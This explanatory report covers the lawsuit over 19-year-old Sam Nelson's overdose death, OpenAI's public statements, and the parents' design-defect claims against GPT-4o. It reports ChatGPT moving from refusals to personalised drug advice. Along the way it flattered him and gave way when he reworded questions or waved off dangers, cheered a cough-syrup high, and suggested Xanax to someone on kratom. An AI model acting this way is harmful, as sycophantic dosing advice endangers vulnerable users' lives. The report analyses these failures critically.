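# OpenAI's response to the Sam Nelson overdose lawsuit

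## Sam Nelson's death and the lawsuit

Sam Nelson was a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced. He died in his bedroom in San Jose on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, the prescription anti-anxiety drug Xanax, and kratom, a lightly regulated plant product with opioid-like effects that is widely sold in American shops. He had been asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about drugs for about 18 months, and he asked it about kratom and Xanax in the hours before he died. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and his stepfather, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 12 May 2026. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT he used is no longer available.

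The chats are known from a news investigation and from the parents' complaint. Turner-Scott, who is an attorney, found the conversations on her son's computer and gave 18 months of logs to the San Francisco news site SFGATE, which published *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) that January. The 57-page complaint reproduces screenshots of chats from April 2023 to his last morning, and the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) describes it in detail. Where the two differ, SFGATE's reading deserves more weight, because lawyers choose screenshots to win a case and SFGATE had no stake in it. However, both rely on the same ChatGPT account, and both reached the public through his family.

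### From refusal to advice

Nelson started using ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, while he was in high school, for homework and general questions. His parents knew and weren't worried. According to the complaint, he assured Turner-Scott that ChatGPT "had to be right" because it could draw on the whole internet.

Sources disagree about how far he had got at university, though the difference doesn't affect the case. SFGATE reports that he started at Merced in the autumn of 2023 and finished his second year in May 2025. According to PPC Land, the complaint says he had finished only his first year, and CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* also describes him as a rising sophomore. Deseret News (2026) calls him a freshman, and Gizmodo calls him a sophomore. SFGATE's opening lines describe him as "on the verge of college" in November 2023, which is more consistent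 with the complaint than with the rest of the article.

The first drug question that SFGATE describes is from 19 November 2023, when Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom would give him a strong high. He explained that he wanted to avoid an overdose and could find little information online. Four seconds later, ChatGPT replied, "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide information or guidance" about drug use. It referred him to a health care professional instead. He typed "Hopefully I don't overdose then" and closed the tab. After Nelson's parents sued, OpenAI pointed to an initial refusal of this kind in its statement to Scripps News.

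The parents allege that from January 2024 Nelson asked ChatGPT how to combine pills, alcohol, nicotine and other drugs safely, often in phrases like "will I be ok if". ChatGPT kept refusing for some months, and a screenshot from 9 April 2024 shows it still declining to answer. The parents say this changed when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model he was using according to the complaint, on 13 May 2024. Their evidence for the following months concerns ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about a user and draws on them in later chats. According to PPC Land's timeline of the complaint, the memory recorded on 3 June that Nelson had a problem with multiple substances, and on 27 June that he was interested in using drugs. Another screenshot shows that by 1 December 2024 ChatGPT was laying out the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another.

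SFGATE found the same drift in the logs and reported more about how Nelson contributed to it. He often presented his questions as idle curiosity, and at other times he gave orders. On 9 December 2024 he asked what quantities of Xanax and alcohol would kill a man of a certain weight and tolerance, and told the chatbot not to "dodge the question". On 3 February 2025 he asked whether he could safely combine a "high dose" of Xanax with cannabis, and ChatGPT told him at some length that he could not. After a short exchange he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", and ChatGPT then recommended a type of cannabis and an upper limit for the Xanax.

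ChatGPT's tone also changed. When Nelson thanked it for an answer about Xanax and alcohol with "love you pookie", it returned the endearment and added a blue heart. In a chat about getting high on cough syrup, it wrote "Hell yes" to the plan, recommended a larger amount for stronger hallucinations, and offered him a playlist. Nearly ten hours after he took the drug, Nelson said he might double the amount next time, and ChatGPT praised his "good harm reduction instincts". Harm reduction tries to lower the danger for people who will use drugs anyway, and it is hard to see how encouraging him to double the amount would do that.

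The parents' screenshots from May 2025 show similar exchanges. On 2 May, according to the complaint, ChatGPT offered Nelson two programmes for lowering his tolerance to kratom and suggested other substances to ease the withdrawal. One was a depressant that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved and that can cause addiction within days. On 13 May, ChatGPT described how a Xanax high would progress for someone of his weight and tolerance.

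By then Nelson was using ChatGPT for nearly everything, including questions about maths, tattoos, religion and an argument with a friend. His parents count about 1,400 messages a month in the period before his death. Turner-Scott told SFGATE that "he felt like ChatGPT was his best friend". He had good grades and a large group of friends, but SFGATE concluded from the logs that he was also anxious and depressed and was taking drugs heavily to treat himself.

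It is unclear why the chatbot's refusals gave way to detailed advice about drugs. SFGATE could not establish the cause, but it offered some possible explanations. OpenAI had written in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. Nelson's stored history was also full by the time he died, so earlier chats about drugs were shaping the new answers. Nelson's parents blame the way OpenAI designed GPT-4o. The timing fits their explanation and the others about equally well. Both of the flat refusals with a known date came before GPT-4o and the detailed advice came after it, but Nelson's history with the chatbot was growing over the same months.

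SFGATE also found that the version he was using had scored 32% on "realistic" cases and 0% on "hard" ones in OpenAI's own tests of health conversations. A newer, more advanced model still scored below 70% on the realistic cases in August 2025.

### The emergency of 17 May

Two weeks before Nelson died, one of his friends used his account to ask ChatGPT about a "Xanax overdose emergency". The friend wrote that Nelson had taken an enormous number of tablets the night before and had such a bad headache that he couldn't type. ChatGPT replied, "You are in a life-threatening medical emergency," and urged him to get help.

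The chat then went on for ten hours. Questions about drugs kept coming from Nelson's account, and ChatGPT's answers became less cautious. It continued to warn him that he was taking dangerous amounts, but it also advised him on lowering his tolerance so that a single tablet would affect him more strongly, and told him that Xanax could reduce the nausea that kratom causes. Some hours in, he seems to have taken Xanax and kratom together. He asked whether the combination could blur his vision, and added that he didn't want to hear "the medical stuff about the dangers".

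ChatGPT correctly told Nelson that his central nervous system might be depressed, but then described what he was feeling as "normal under the influence of that combo" and "probably just a temporary side effect". Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that the blurred vision could have been a sign that Nelson's nervous system was starting to shut down. Smolin said he would have told Nelson that the worry was justified and that he couldn't answer without discussing the dangers.

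The drugs wore off and Nelson survived. After mixing kratom and Xanax, he had asked ChatGPT about a worrying symptom, and its reassurance had turned out to be right. According to PPC Land's timeline of the complaint, he was using ChatGPT again on 26 May, nine days after the emergency, and it advised him on how to make the most of a bottle of cough syrup.

That same month he told his mother that he was struggling with alcohol. On Friday 30 May she took him to a local Kaiser Permanente clinic, where he had a health screening and got a number to call for a psychiatrist appointment. That evening they ate at Panda Express, his favourite restaurant. Then he stayed up late playing video games.

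### The last conversation

Nelson's final chat began with a question about 7-OH, a much stronger relative of kratom that he may have been using. He told ChatGPT how much kratom he had taken. At 12:21 a.m. on 31 May he asked, "Can xanax alleviate kratom induced nausea in small amounts?"

In the log SFGATE read, ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he had not taken "other depressants like alcohol". It also told him that Xanax could calm his body and "smooth out the tail end of the high". Under the heading "Your Best Move Right Now", it advised him to sip cold lemon water, lie down propped up, and take a small, specified amount of Xanax only if the symptoms felt intense or he was anxious. It offered to "troubleshoot further" if he was still nauseous after an hour, and listed a combination with Benadryl, a sedating allergy medicine, as one option.

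The parents describe the conversation more harshly. Their lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, says that ChatGPT "actively coached him to mix Kratom and Xanax" and gave him an "unprompted and lethal dosage recommendation". The complaint, as quoted in Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, alleges that ChatGPT "did not tell Sam that this recommended combination would likely kill him". Matthew Bergman, one of the parents' lawyers, goes further in the press release, saying that ChatGPT recommended the drugs without "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal".

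The log does not support these claims equally. The complaint's claim is narrow, and nothing in SFGATE's account contradicts it. ChatGPT called the mix dangerous, but SFGATE quotes no line in which it told Nelson that following the advice would probably kill him. Bergman's claim is much harder to defend, because the complaint quotes a warning from earlier in the same conversation. ChatGPT had written that mixing sedatives with benzodiazepines, the class of drugs that includes Xanax, to reach a drowsy "nodding" state is "how people stop breathing", which is a warning about death even though it doesn't use the word. "Unprompted" is also only partly right. Nelson brought up Xanax himself, but he did not ask for a figure in his question, and ChatGPT gave him one.

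But the warning does not make this good advice. Nelson's parents say ChatGPT directly contradicted itself by writing that such mixtures stop people breathing and then, in the same chat, suggesting Xanax to someone high on kratom. Smolin told SFGATE that he would never recommend any dose of another depressant to a person using kratom. He also objected that AI does not ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice needs. The obvious question here was whether Nelson had been drinking, and a blood test later showed that he had.

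Some details of the last night come only from Nelson's parents. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to go to a "dark, quiet room", that he had blurred vision and hiccups, which can be a sign of shallow breathing, and that ChatGPT never recommended medical attention. SFGATE does not mention the room or the hiccups, and it reports the blurred vision as part of the chat of 17 May, though he could have had the symptom twice.

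The sources also differ on the amount of kratom, which SFGATE gives in grams and PPC Land gives as the same number of milligrams, a thousandth as much. Grams must be right. Nelson used grams in his first question, in 2023, PPC Land itself uses them for the tolerance programme of 2 May, and ChatGPT is unlikely to have called a few milligrams excessive.

### How he died

At about 1:45 on Saturday afternoon, Turner-Scott was getting ready to go to Costco and went to ask her son whether he wanted anything. She found him not breathing, with blue lips. She pounded on his chest to try to restart his heart while Angus Scott called 911. About half an hour later, a paramedic told her there was nothing more they could do.

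A toxicology report a couple of weeks later attributed Nelson's death to a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which probably depressed his central nervous system until he asphyxiated. The following week, Turner-Scott opened Nelson's computer to look for his friends' contact details and saw the conversation with ChatGPT.

All three substances are central nervous system depressants, which slow the brain and body. A group of cells in the brainstem keeps up the rhythm of breathing during sleep and speeds it up when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Alcohol and Xanax both strengthen the main chemical signal that quiets brain cells. Opioids slow breathing by a different route, and the active compounds in kratom act on some of the same receptors. The effects of these substances at least add up, so a mixture can be fatal even to someone who has survived similar amounts of each one alone.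 Breaths become shallow and far apart. Carbon dioxide rises, but the sedated brainstem doesn't produce the usual urge to breathe, and the person is too deeply asleep to wake up and gasp. Oxygen then runs short, which turns the lips blue, and eventually the heart stops.

### The suit

When SFGATE published its investigation, Turner-Scott had spent more than 40 hours going through the logs and did not have the energy to sue. Four months later, she and Angus Scott filed their complaint in San Francisco County Superior Court. Tech Justice Law, the Social Media Victims Law Center and a technology accountability project at Yale Law School represent them. The defendants are Altman and four OpenAI entities: OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI OpCo LLC, OpenAI Holdings LLC and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI Group PBC was created in OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, after Nelson's death, and the parents are suing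 it as the successor to the earlier companies.

PPC Land lists nine claims:

- strict product liability for defective design, under which a company answers for a dangerous flaw in a product's design even if it took care
- strict product liability for failure to warn
- negligence for defective design, which does require the parents to show carelessness
- negligence for failure to warn
- negligence based on the unauthorised practice of medicine
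- violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices
- negligent undertaking, against Altman personally, for taking on a duty to protect others and carrying it out carelessly
- wrongful death, for the family's own loss
- a survival action, for claims that Nelson could have brought himself had he lived

The first four claims rest on ChatGPT being a faulty product, and the fifth on it acting as an unlicensed doctor. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* reports that the complaint also calls ChatGPT a "drug coach".

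The parents want compensatory and punitive damages and a court order requiring changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI would have to make ChatGPT refuse questions about illicit drugs, however the user rephrases them, end conversations automatically during a medical crisis, and add comprehensive safety warnings. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports that the parents also want OpenAI to remove GPT-4o from consumer use, although OpenAI has already retired it.

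Finally, the parents ask the court to order a pause on ChatGPT Health until independent third parties certify that it is safe. OpenAI launched the product in January 2026, after Nelson's death. It can connect to a user's medical records and wellness apps.

In September 2026 the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported that Turner-Scott had testified to the US Congress that ChatGPT assured her son the combination was safe. Her account is stronger than what SFGATE found in the chat log for the last night. It is closer to the chat of 17 May, when he asked about his blurred vision and ChatGPT told him it was normal.

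## What OpenAI said in reply

OpenAI has commented on Nelson's death twice, in January 2026 for SFGATE's investigation and on 12 May 2026, when his parents sued. Each time, a spokesperson sent reporters a few sentences. In both statements, OpenAI neither admitted nor expressly denied fault.

### The January statement

OpenAI declined to answer SFGATE's detailed questions on the record. Instead, a spokesperson, Kayla Wood, emailed a statement that called the death "a heartbreaking situation" and said the company's thoughts were with the family. The rest of her statement was about ChatGPT in general. Wood wrote that OpenAI's models "are designed to respond with care" to sensitive questions by giving factual information, refusing requests for harmful content or handling them safely, and encouraging users to seek support in the real world. She added that OpenAI was still improving how its models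 respond to signs of distress, with guidance from clinicians and health experts.

Wood's statement is hard to reconcile with the chat in which ChatGPT wrote "Hell yes" to Nelson's plan to get high on cough syrup. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because she was describing what OpenAI designs its models to do, and a model can fail to behave as designed. She did not say whether that happened here.

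OpenAI gave the Daily Mail the same statement, and Fox News repeated it. Fox News also reported, without quoting anyone, that OpenAI said ChatGPT is prohibited from offering detailed guidance on illicit drug use. If a spokesperson did say that, it is the closest OpenAI has come to conceding that the chats broke its own rules. But the evidence is weak, because SFGATE had already made the same point based on OpenAI's stated rules, and Fox News was retelling SFGATE's story, partly by way of the New York Post. Fox News also got details wrong, such as dating the chat about Xanax and cannabis to February 2023, two years too early.

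### The May statement, claim by claim

OpenAI replied to the lawsuit on the day the parents filed it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), last updated at about midday in California, quotes the reply. Reuters attributed it to a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, in a story that ran as Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). The legal news service Law360 did the same, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*. CBS News attributed it to the company, and The New York Times, as quoted by Engadget, attributed it to an unnamed spokesperson. The quotations match wherever they overlap, so OpenAI almost certainly sent every outlet the same prepared text, which editors cut to different lengths.

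OpenAI's statement opens with "This is a heartbreaking situation, and our thoughts are with the family." OpenAI often uses words like these. When it was sued over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, it called that "an incredibly heartbreaking situation", as Fortune (2025) reported, and promised to review the filings. In its published comments about Nelson, OpenAI expresses sympathy but does not make that promise, apologize, or say what it thinks caused his death.

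OpenAI then said that Nelson had been talking to "an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available". This helps the parents a little, because OpenAI treated the conversations as real and did not suggest that anyone had altered or invented the logs.

OpenAI did not say which version it meant. The parents say their son was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026, about eight months after he died. OpenAI also periodically updated its models while they were available, so "an earlier version" could mean GPT-4o as a whole or only the form it had in May 2025. Press reports added to the ambiguity, with CBS News writing that the version "has since been updated" and the ABA Journal calling it "outdated". An updated model, unlike a withdrawn one, may still be in use with most of its old behaviour.

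OpenAI also gave no reason for withdrawing the model. A company might retire a model because it is dangerous, or because a newer one is better or cheaper to run. OpenAI did not say that the old version had a problem, or that a newer one would have answered Nelson differently, though its sentence could lead readers to assume that withdrawing the old version removed the problem.

OpenAI also said that "ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical or mental health care". Nelson's parents accuse the company of practising medicine without a licence, and Bloomberg Law reports that they also rely on a California provision that prohibits AI from implying that its medical advice comes from a licensed professional. The disclaimer seems to respond to these claims but does not contradict them, because a chatbot can be a poor substitute for a doctor and still give medical advice, which is roughly what the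 parents allege. OpenAI did not say whether ChatGPT had told Nelson about this limit, or how the limit fits with the way the company offers ChatGPT to people with health questions.

In the same sentence, OpenAI said it had "continued to strengthen" how ChatGPT responds in "sensitive and acute situations", with input from mental health experts. It also said the safeguards "in ChatGPT today" are designed to identify distress, handle harmful requests safely and guide users to real-world help. Like Wood in January, OpenAI described what the safeguards are meant to do. It gave no test results, dates or examples of questions that ChatGPT now handles differently.

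These safeguards also do not fit Nelson's case well. References to distress and mental health experts would be expected in a reply to a suicide case, and OpenAI had already faced several of those. Nelson was anxious and depressed, but his parents describe his death as an accident, and many of his questions were attempts to avoid an overdose. On his last night he asked whether one drug would settle the nausea caused by another. A safeguard designed to detect despair could easily miss that question, and a toxicologist would be more useful than a psychotherapist in designing one that catches it. "Acute situations" could include an overdose, and "harmful requests" could include questions about mixing drugs, but OpenAI did not say that they do.

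Finally, OpenAI said that it was continuing to improve this work "in close consultation with clinicians". It didn't name the clinicians or say what they specialised in, what they had recommended or whether it had followed their advice. The claim may well be true, but nobody outside the company could check it from the statement. In October 2026, Giacomazzo reported in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that OpenAI had again spoken of working with clinicians, identifying distress and directing users to real-world help, this time about a woman who died by suicide in February 2025.

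### What changed between January and May

OpenAI reused much of its January statement. It repeated the condolence nearly word for word and only slightly changed the passages on distress, harmful requests, real-world help and clinicians.

The two additions are the line about an earlier version and the medical disclaimer. If "earlier version" means GPT-4o as a whole, Wood could not have used that line in January, because OpenAI had not yet retired the model. She could have included the disclaimer, but it appeared only after the parents accused OpenAI of practising medicine, which suggests that OpenAI wrote it with the lawsuit in mind.

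OpenAI's May statement also left out two things Wood had said in January. Wood's list of what the models are designed to do began with "providing factual information", a phrase that was gone by May, when the parents were suing over information that ChatGPT had given their son. Wood had also written of "refusing or safely handling requests for harmful content". In May OpenAI wrote only of handling harmful requests safely, and didn't mention refusal, which the parents want the court to order. These omissions may not reflect a change of policy, since whoever drafted the second statement may just have wanted a shorter one.

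The most important change is probably the word "today". Wood wrote about "our models" in general, which still included GPT-4o. In May OpenAI vouched only for the safeguards in the current ChatGPT. That claim is easier to defend, but it has no bearing on whether the safeguards worked in May 2025.

### What OpenAI left out

Neither statement, as quoted by the outlets above, addresses what ChatGPT told Nelson. OpenAI addressed this only in its reply to Scripps News, where it pointed to an initial refusal. That doesn't answer the parents' case, which is about what ChatGPT did after it stopped refusing.

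OpenAI has not said whether the chats broke its rules. SFGATE concluded that they did, since under OpenAI's stated protocols ChatGPT should never have given such detailed advice on illicit drugs. The parents allege, as quoted by Bloomberg Law, that the advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics". Either OpenAI's safeguards failed over many months, or its rules allowed ChatGPT to encourage a teenager's drug use.

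OpenAI also did not mention ChatGPT Health in its published reply, though the parents want the court to pause it. Reuters reported that in May people could still only join a waiting list for it, and that, by OpenAI's count, 40 million users were asking ChatGPT about health care every day. The reply also did not address the allegations that ChatGPT told Nelson how to obtain illicit drugs, or that OpenAI skipped necessary safety tests to release GPT-4o ahead of competitors such as Google.

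OpenAI didn't blame Nelson either, although it could have argued that he misused ChatGPT. Its usage policies forbid using the product for illicit activities or tailored medical advice, and in an earlier case it had argued that a user who killed himself was misusing ChatGPT.

Some of this silence is ordinary, since defendants rarely discuss the facts on the day someone sues them because anything a spokesperson says can be used against them in court. The silence in January is a little harder to excuse, because Nelson's family had not yet sued and SFGATE had asked the company specific questions. But seven other lawsuits had been filed against OpenAI on a single day two months earlier, so its lawyers had good reason to expect another.

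### Whether OpenAI has denied wrongdoing

In its quoted statements about Nelson, OpenAI has not explicitly denied wrongdoing. It has not said that ChatGPT's advice was safe, that the advice played no part in his death, or that his parents' allegations are false. The CSR Journal's *OpenAI Faces Legal Action Over Teenager's Death Linked to ChatGPT Advice* reports that OpenAI "denies any accountability", but the words it attributes to the company only offer condolences and mention a withdrawn version and newer safeguards. The denial seems to be the journalist's interpretation. This is understandable, because OpenAI is plainly not accepting blame when it points to an old version and a medical disclaimer, but readers could mistake the interpretation for OpenAI's own statement.

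OpenAI does sometimes issue flat denials. In September 2026, families suing over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, alleged that executives responsible for its public relations had overruled its safety team, which wanted to refer an account to the authorities. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that a lawyer in the case was making "false claims" and called one of them "absolutely false", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). However, he was defending named colleagues against a claim about one internal decision. A flat denial about a chatbot's answers is much riskier when the other side has the transcripts.

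A mild press statement is also a poor guide to what OpenAI will argue in court. The best comparison is the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued in the same court. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported that on the first day OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. Three months later, Kang's (2025) *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* reported that the company had told the court the boy's own misuse of ChatGPT was to blame. *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, describes that filing as a general denial, which in California disputes every allegation in a complaint. OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State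 University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that OpenAI argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

On the Raine case's timetable, OpenAI would have answered the lawsuit by Nelson's parents in August 2026. By early December, no report of an answer or a motion to dismiss had surfaced, though OpenAI could have filed either without attracting press attention. There is also no sign that OpenAI later commented publicly on Nelson. When Turner-Scott took her case to Congress that September, the summary in NDTV's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026) gave her account but no response from OpenAI.

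One possible reason for the delay is that a San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman, is handling many of the suits against OpenAI together. Judges in coordinated litigation often postpone individual answers while they settle a common procedure. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen of these suits in July 2026, and that lawyers for the families told the court the number could reach 50 or more. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). It is not clear whether the Nelson case is one of them, but his parents sued in the same court on similar claims, and two of the groups representing them also represent families in the coordinated suits. In those suits, OpenAI has already argued that ChatGPT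 is a service and not a product, which would defeat the product liability claims if the court agreed.

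## The parents' case that the product's design is to blame

Nelson's parents need ChatGPT to count as a product because most of their case is about how OpenAI built it. They argue that ChatGPT's early refusals show OpenAI knew how to make a chatbot that refused. After OpenAI released GPT-4o, with new published rules on topics such as drug use, ChatGPT began giving advice instead of refusing. The parents claim that for a year GPT-4o worked roughly as OpenAI designed it, rather than malfunctioning once, and that the design was dangerous for someone like their son.

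In their complaint, the parents blame five features, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026): stored memory, a human-like manner, flattery, a short context window, and a design that encourages long conversations. None of these is specific to drugs, and many users like some of them. The argument is strongest when the features are considered together. Nelson had a drug problem, and ChatGPT had a stored record of it. It talked to him like a friend, backed down when he objected, and kept offering to continue the conversation.

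### Stored memory

ChatGPT's memory consists of short notes about the user. During a chat, the model picks out details that might be useful later, and the software adds them to the text the model receives in new chats. The model itself doesn't change. In April 2025 OpenAI extended the feature for paying users so that ChatGPT could also draw on their past conversations.

The parents allege that OpenAI turned memory on by default, and that one of the saved notes recorded a "severe" substance use disorder. A doctor who read that in a patient's file would become more careful, but the parents say ChatGPT used it to personalise its drug advice. The logs contain personalised advice, such as a description of a Xanax high for someone of Nelson's weight and tolerance.

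This is probably the parents' best point, because OpenAI can't easily argue that ChatGPT had no way to tell Nelson from a curious stranger. The parents would have a harder time proving that the notes shaped the answers. Nelson sometimes typed in a weight and a tolerance himself, as he did on 9 December 2024, and ChatGPT could have tailored those answers without any memory. If OpenAI still has the model, experts could ask it the same questions with and without the notes and compare the results.

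### A human-like manner

GPT-4o wrote in the first person, with expressions of sympathy and promises to be available. Its message to Nelson on 3 September 2024 included "You're never alone", and the complaint also quotes "I'm here whenever you need to talk, no matter what". Chatbots learn this style from human text, but developers can strengthen or weaken it in later training, so the tone is partly OpenAI's choice. The parents argue that the tone made the advice seem to come from a trusted person, which made it harder for Nelson to judge the advice critically. His mother's remark that ChatGPT seemed like his best friend supports their argument, as do the endearments exchanged in the logs.

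However, Nelson told his mother he trusted ChatGPT because it had access to everything on the internet. His parents also thought of it as an advanced search engine, and people can trust a search engine too much even if it doesn't use a warm tone. ChatGPT had also used "I" when it refused him in 2023, so its use of the first person can't explain why its answers changed. Its manner may have done more to keep him coming back than to make him believe its answers.

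### Flattery and giving way

The parents allege that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to flatter and validate users, and that the model quickly reversed its position when Nelson showed even mild displeasure. AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training can reward this tendency because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

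The logs support the second half of this argument well. ChatGPT dropped its objection to Xanax and cannabis in February 2025 once Nelson reworded the question, and on 17 May it reassured him after he dismissed the dangers.

The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI made this admission in late April 2025 about an update that it had released days earlier and was already withdrawing. The admission is narrower than the parents need because the update was released after the February exchange and withdrawn before the May exchanges. But the episode shows that OpenAI could make the model more or less flattering through training, and that it knew about the problem a month before Nelson died.

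The word "engineered" is disputable, since the flattery may have been a side effect that OpenAI failed to remove. That would matter less to a strict liability claim, which concerns the product rather than the company's intentions.

### A short context window

A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, including the conversation so far. When a conversation outgrows the window, the oldest part drops out and the model can no longer use it. The parents allege that OpenAI gave GPT-4o a "compressed" window. They say this removed earlier warnings and refusals, so the model based each new answer on a conversation in which Nelson's drug use had come to look normal.

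This is the weakest of the five allegations. GPT-4o had a context window of 128,000 tokens, or nearly 100,000 words of English, which was as large as its predecessor's and much larger than the original GPT-4's. The parents have a better argument about the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI chose to limit most users to part of that window, depending on what they paid.

Even the full context window would not have carried warnings from one chat to the next, because a new chat starts with only what memory supplies. Window size also does not easily explain the last night. ChatGPT suggested Xanax in the same conversation in which it had warned about breathing, so the warning was probably still in the window.

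The ten-hour chat of 17 May fits the theory better. It began with an emergency warning and gradually shifted to reassurance, and it may have become too long for a small context window. But OpenAI later said that safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. That explanation fits at least as well, and a larger window wouldn't fix the problem.

The allegation is also in some tension with the one about memory, since the parents blame ChatGPT both for keeping too much and for losing too much. They could reconcile the two by arguing that OpenAI's system kept a record of Nelson's interest in drugs but lost the reasons ChatGPT had given for refusing him. That would be a fair criticism of what OpenAI chose to store, and it doesn't depend on the size of the context window.

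### Engagement over many turns

The parents allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make conversations longer and more frequent. Their complaint includes graphs showing that Nelson's use rose from a few dozen messages a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 a month near the end, or more than 45 a day. Meetali Jain, one of their lawyers, said in Tech Justice Law's press release that ChatGPT is "deliberately designed to maximize engagement with users, whatever the cost".

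In the logs, this mostly appears as offers to do more, such as the playlist for Nelson's cough syrup high. The offer on his last night to "troubleshoot further" is much more serious, because it gave him a reason to wait and come back to the chatbot when he may have needed an ambulance.

The message counts are weaker evidence. Nelson only started using ChatGPT in spring 2023, so the graph starts with his first weeks using it, and by 2025 he was using it for nearly everything. His use could have grown because OpenAI designed ChatGPT to hook him or because he found it useful. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it does not judge ChatGPT's success by the time people spend on it. To show otherwise, the parents' lawyers would need internal documents, such as records of what OpenAI measured when it compared versions of the model. They can demand these if the case reaches discovery.

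### The week of safety testing

The parents also say that OpenAI would have caught these problems if it had tested GPT-4o properly. They allege that the company planned to release the model later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its rival, Gemini, the next day. The earlier date allegedly cut months of planned safety evaluation to about a week. Some staff wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the parents say Altman personally overruled them.

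Their evidence comes largely from people who worked at OpenAI. The complaint quotes an employee as saying "We basically failed at the process". It also quotes OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses severe risks, as calling the timetable "squeezed". The complaint cites the resignations of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, who left the day after the launch, and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems. Leike left a few days later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

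The allegations about testing and flattery do not depend on Nelson's chats. Two of the groups representing his parents had already made similar allegations on behalf of another user in Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc. Amended Complaint* (2025). When The Washington Post reported on the shortened testing in July 2024, OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

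I would not put much weight on every witness here.

The short timetable is fairly well supported, but Sutskever did not publicly give it as his reason for leaving. The complaint also quotes William Saunders, a former research engineer, describing safety work as "rushed and not very solid", but he left OpenAI in February 2024, before GPT-4o's final testing.

It is also unclear whether longer testing would have helped Nelson. The preparedness team looks for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and might never have asked about kratom. He also died more than a year after the launch. That gap weakens the link between the rushed testing and his death, but it doesn't help OpenAI much, because a company has less excuse for missing a fault the longer it has had to find it.

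The allegation matters most to the negligence claims, the claim against Altman and the request for punitive damages, because these all depend on how people behaved. It matters much less to the strict liability claims.

### California's two tests for a defective design

California's modern rule on design defects comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case in which falling lumber injured a construction worker as he escaped from a loader that was starting to tip. The state's Supreme Court held that an injured person can prove such a defect in either of two ways.

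Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Because the test concerns ordinary users, Nelson's own belief that ChatGPT "had to be right" doesn't settle the question. But the parents don't need to show that people expect ChatGPT to be infallible. If a chatbot has just warned that a kind of mixture stops people breathing, an ordinary user would surely expect it not to suggest a similar one to someone who has taken kratom.

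OpenAI could answer that people know chatbots make mistakes, and that ChatGPT displays a notice saying so. It could also rely on *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which the same court limited the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. If jurors would need experts to help them weigh technical choices, they have to use the other test. A judge could easily decide that context windows and training methods are too technical. The contradictory advice is much easier to judge, so the parents would do better under this test if they focused on what ChatGPT told their son rather than on the five features.

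Under the other test, jurors weigh the design's risks against its benefits. The parents would first have to show that the design helped cause Nelson's death. OpenAI would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers. This reversal of the usual burden helps the parents because OpenAI has most of the evidence. Jurors can consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what costs and drawbacks that design would have had.

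The danger, a fatal overdose, was extremely serious. Its likelihood is much less certain, because a few known deaths aren't enough to establish how often ChatGPT gives dangerous drug advice or how often people follow it. The parents can cite the April 2024 refusal as evidence that a safer design was feasible, because OpenAI already had one. But one refusal doesn't prove that the older model would have kept refusing for another year, especially if a user repeatedly rephrased his questions.

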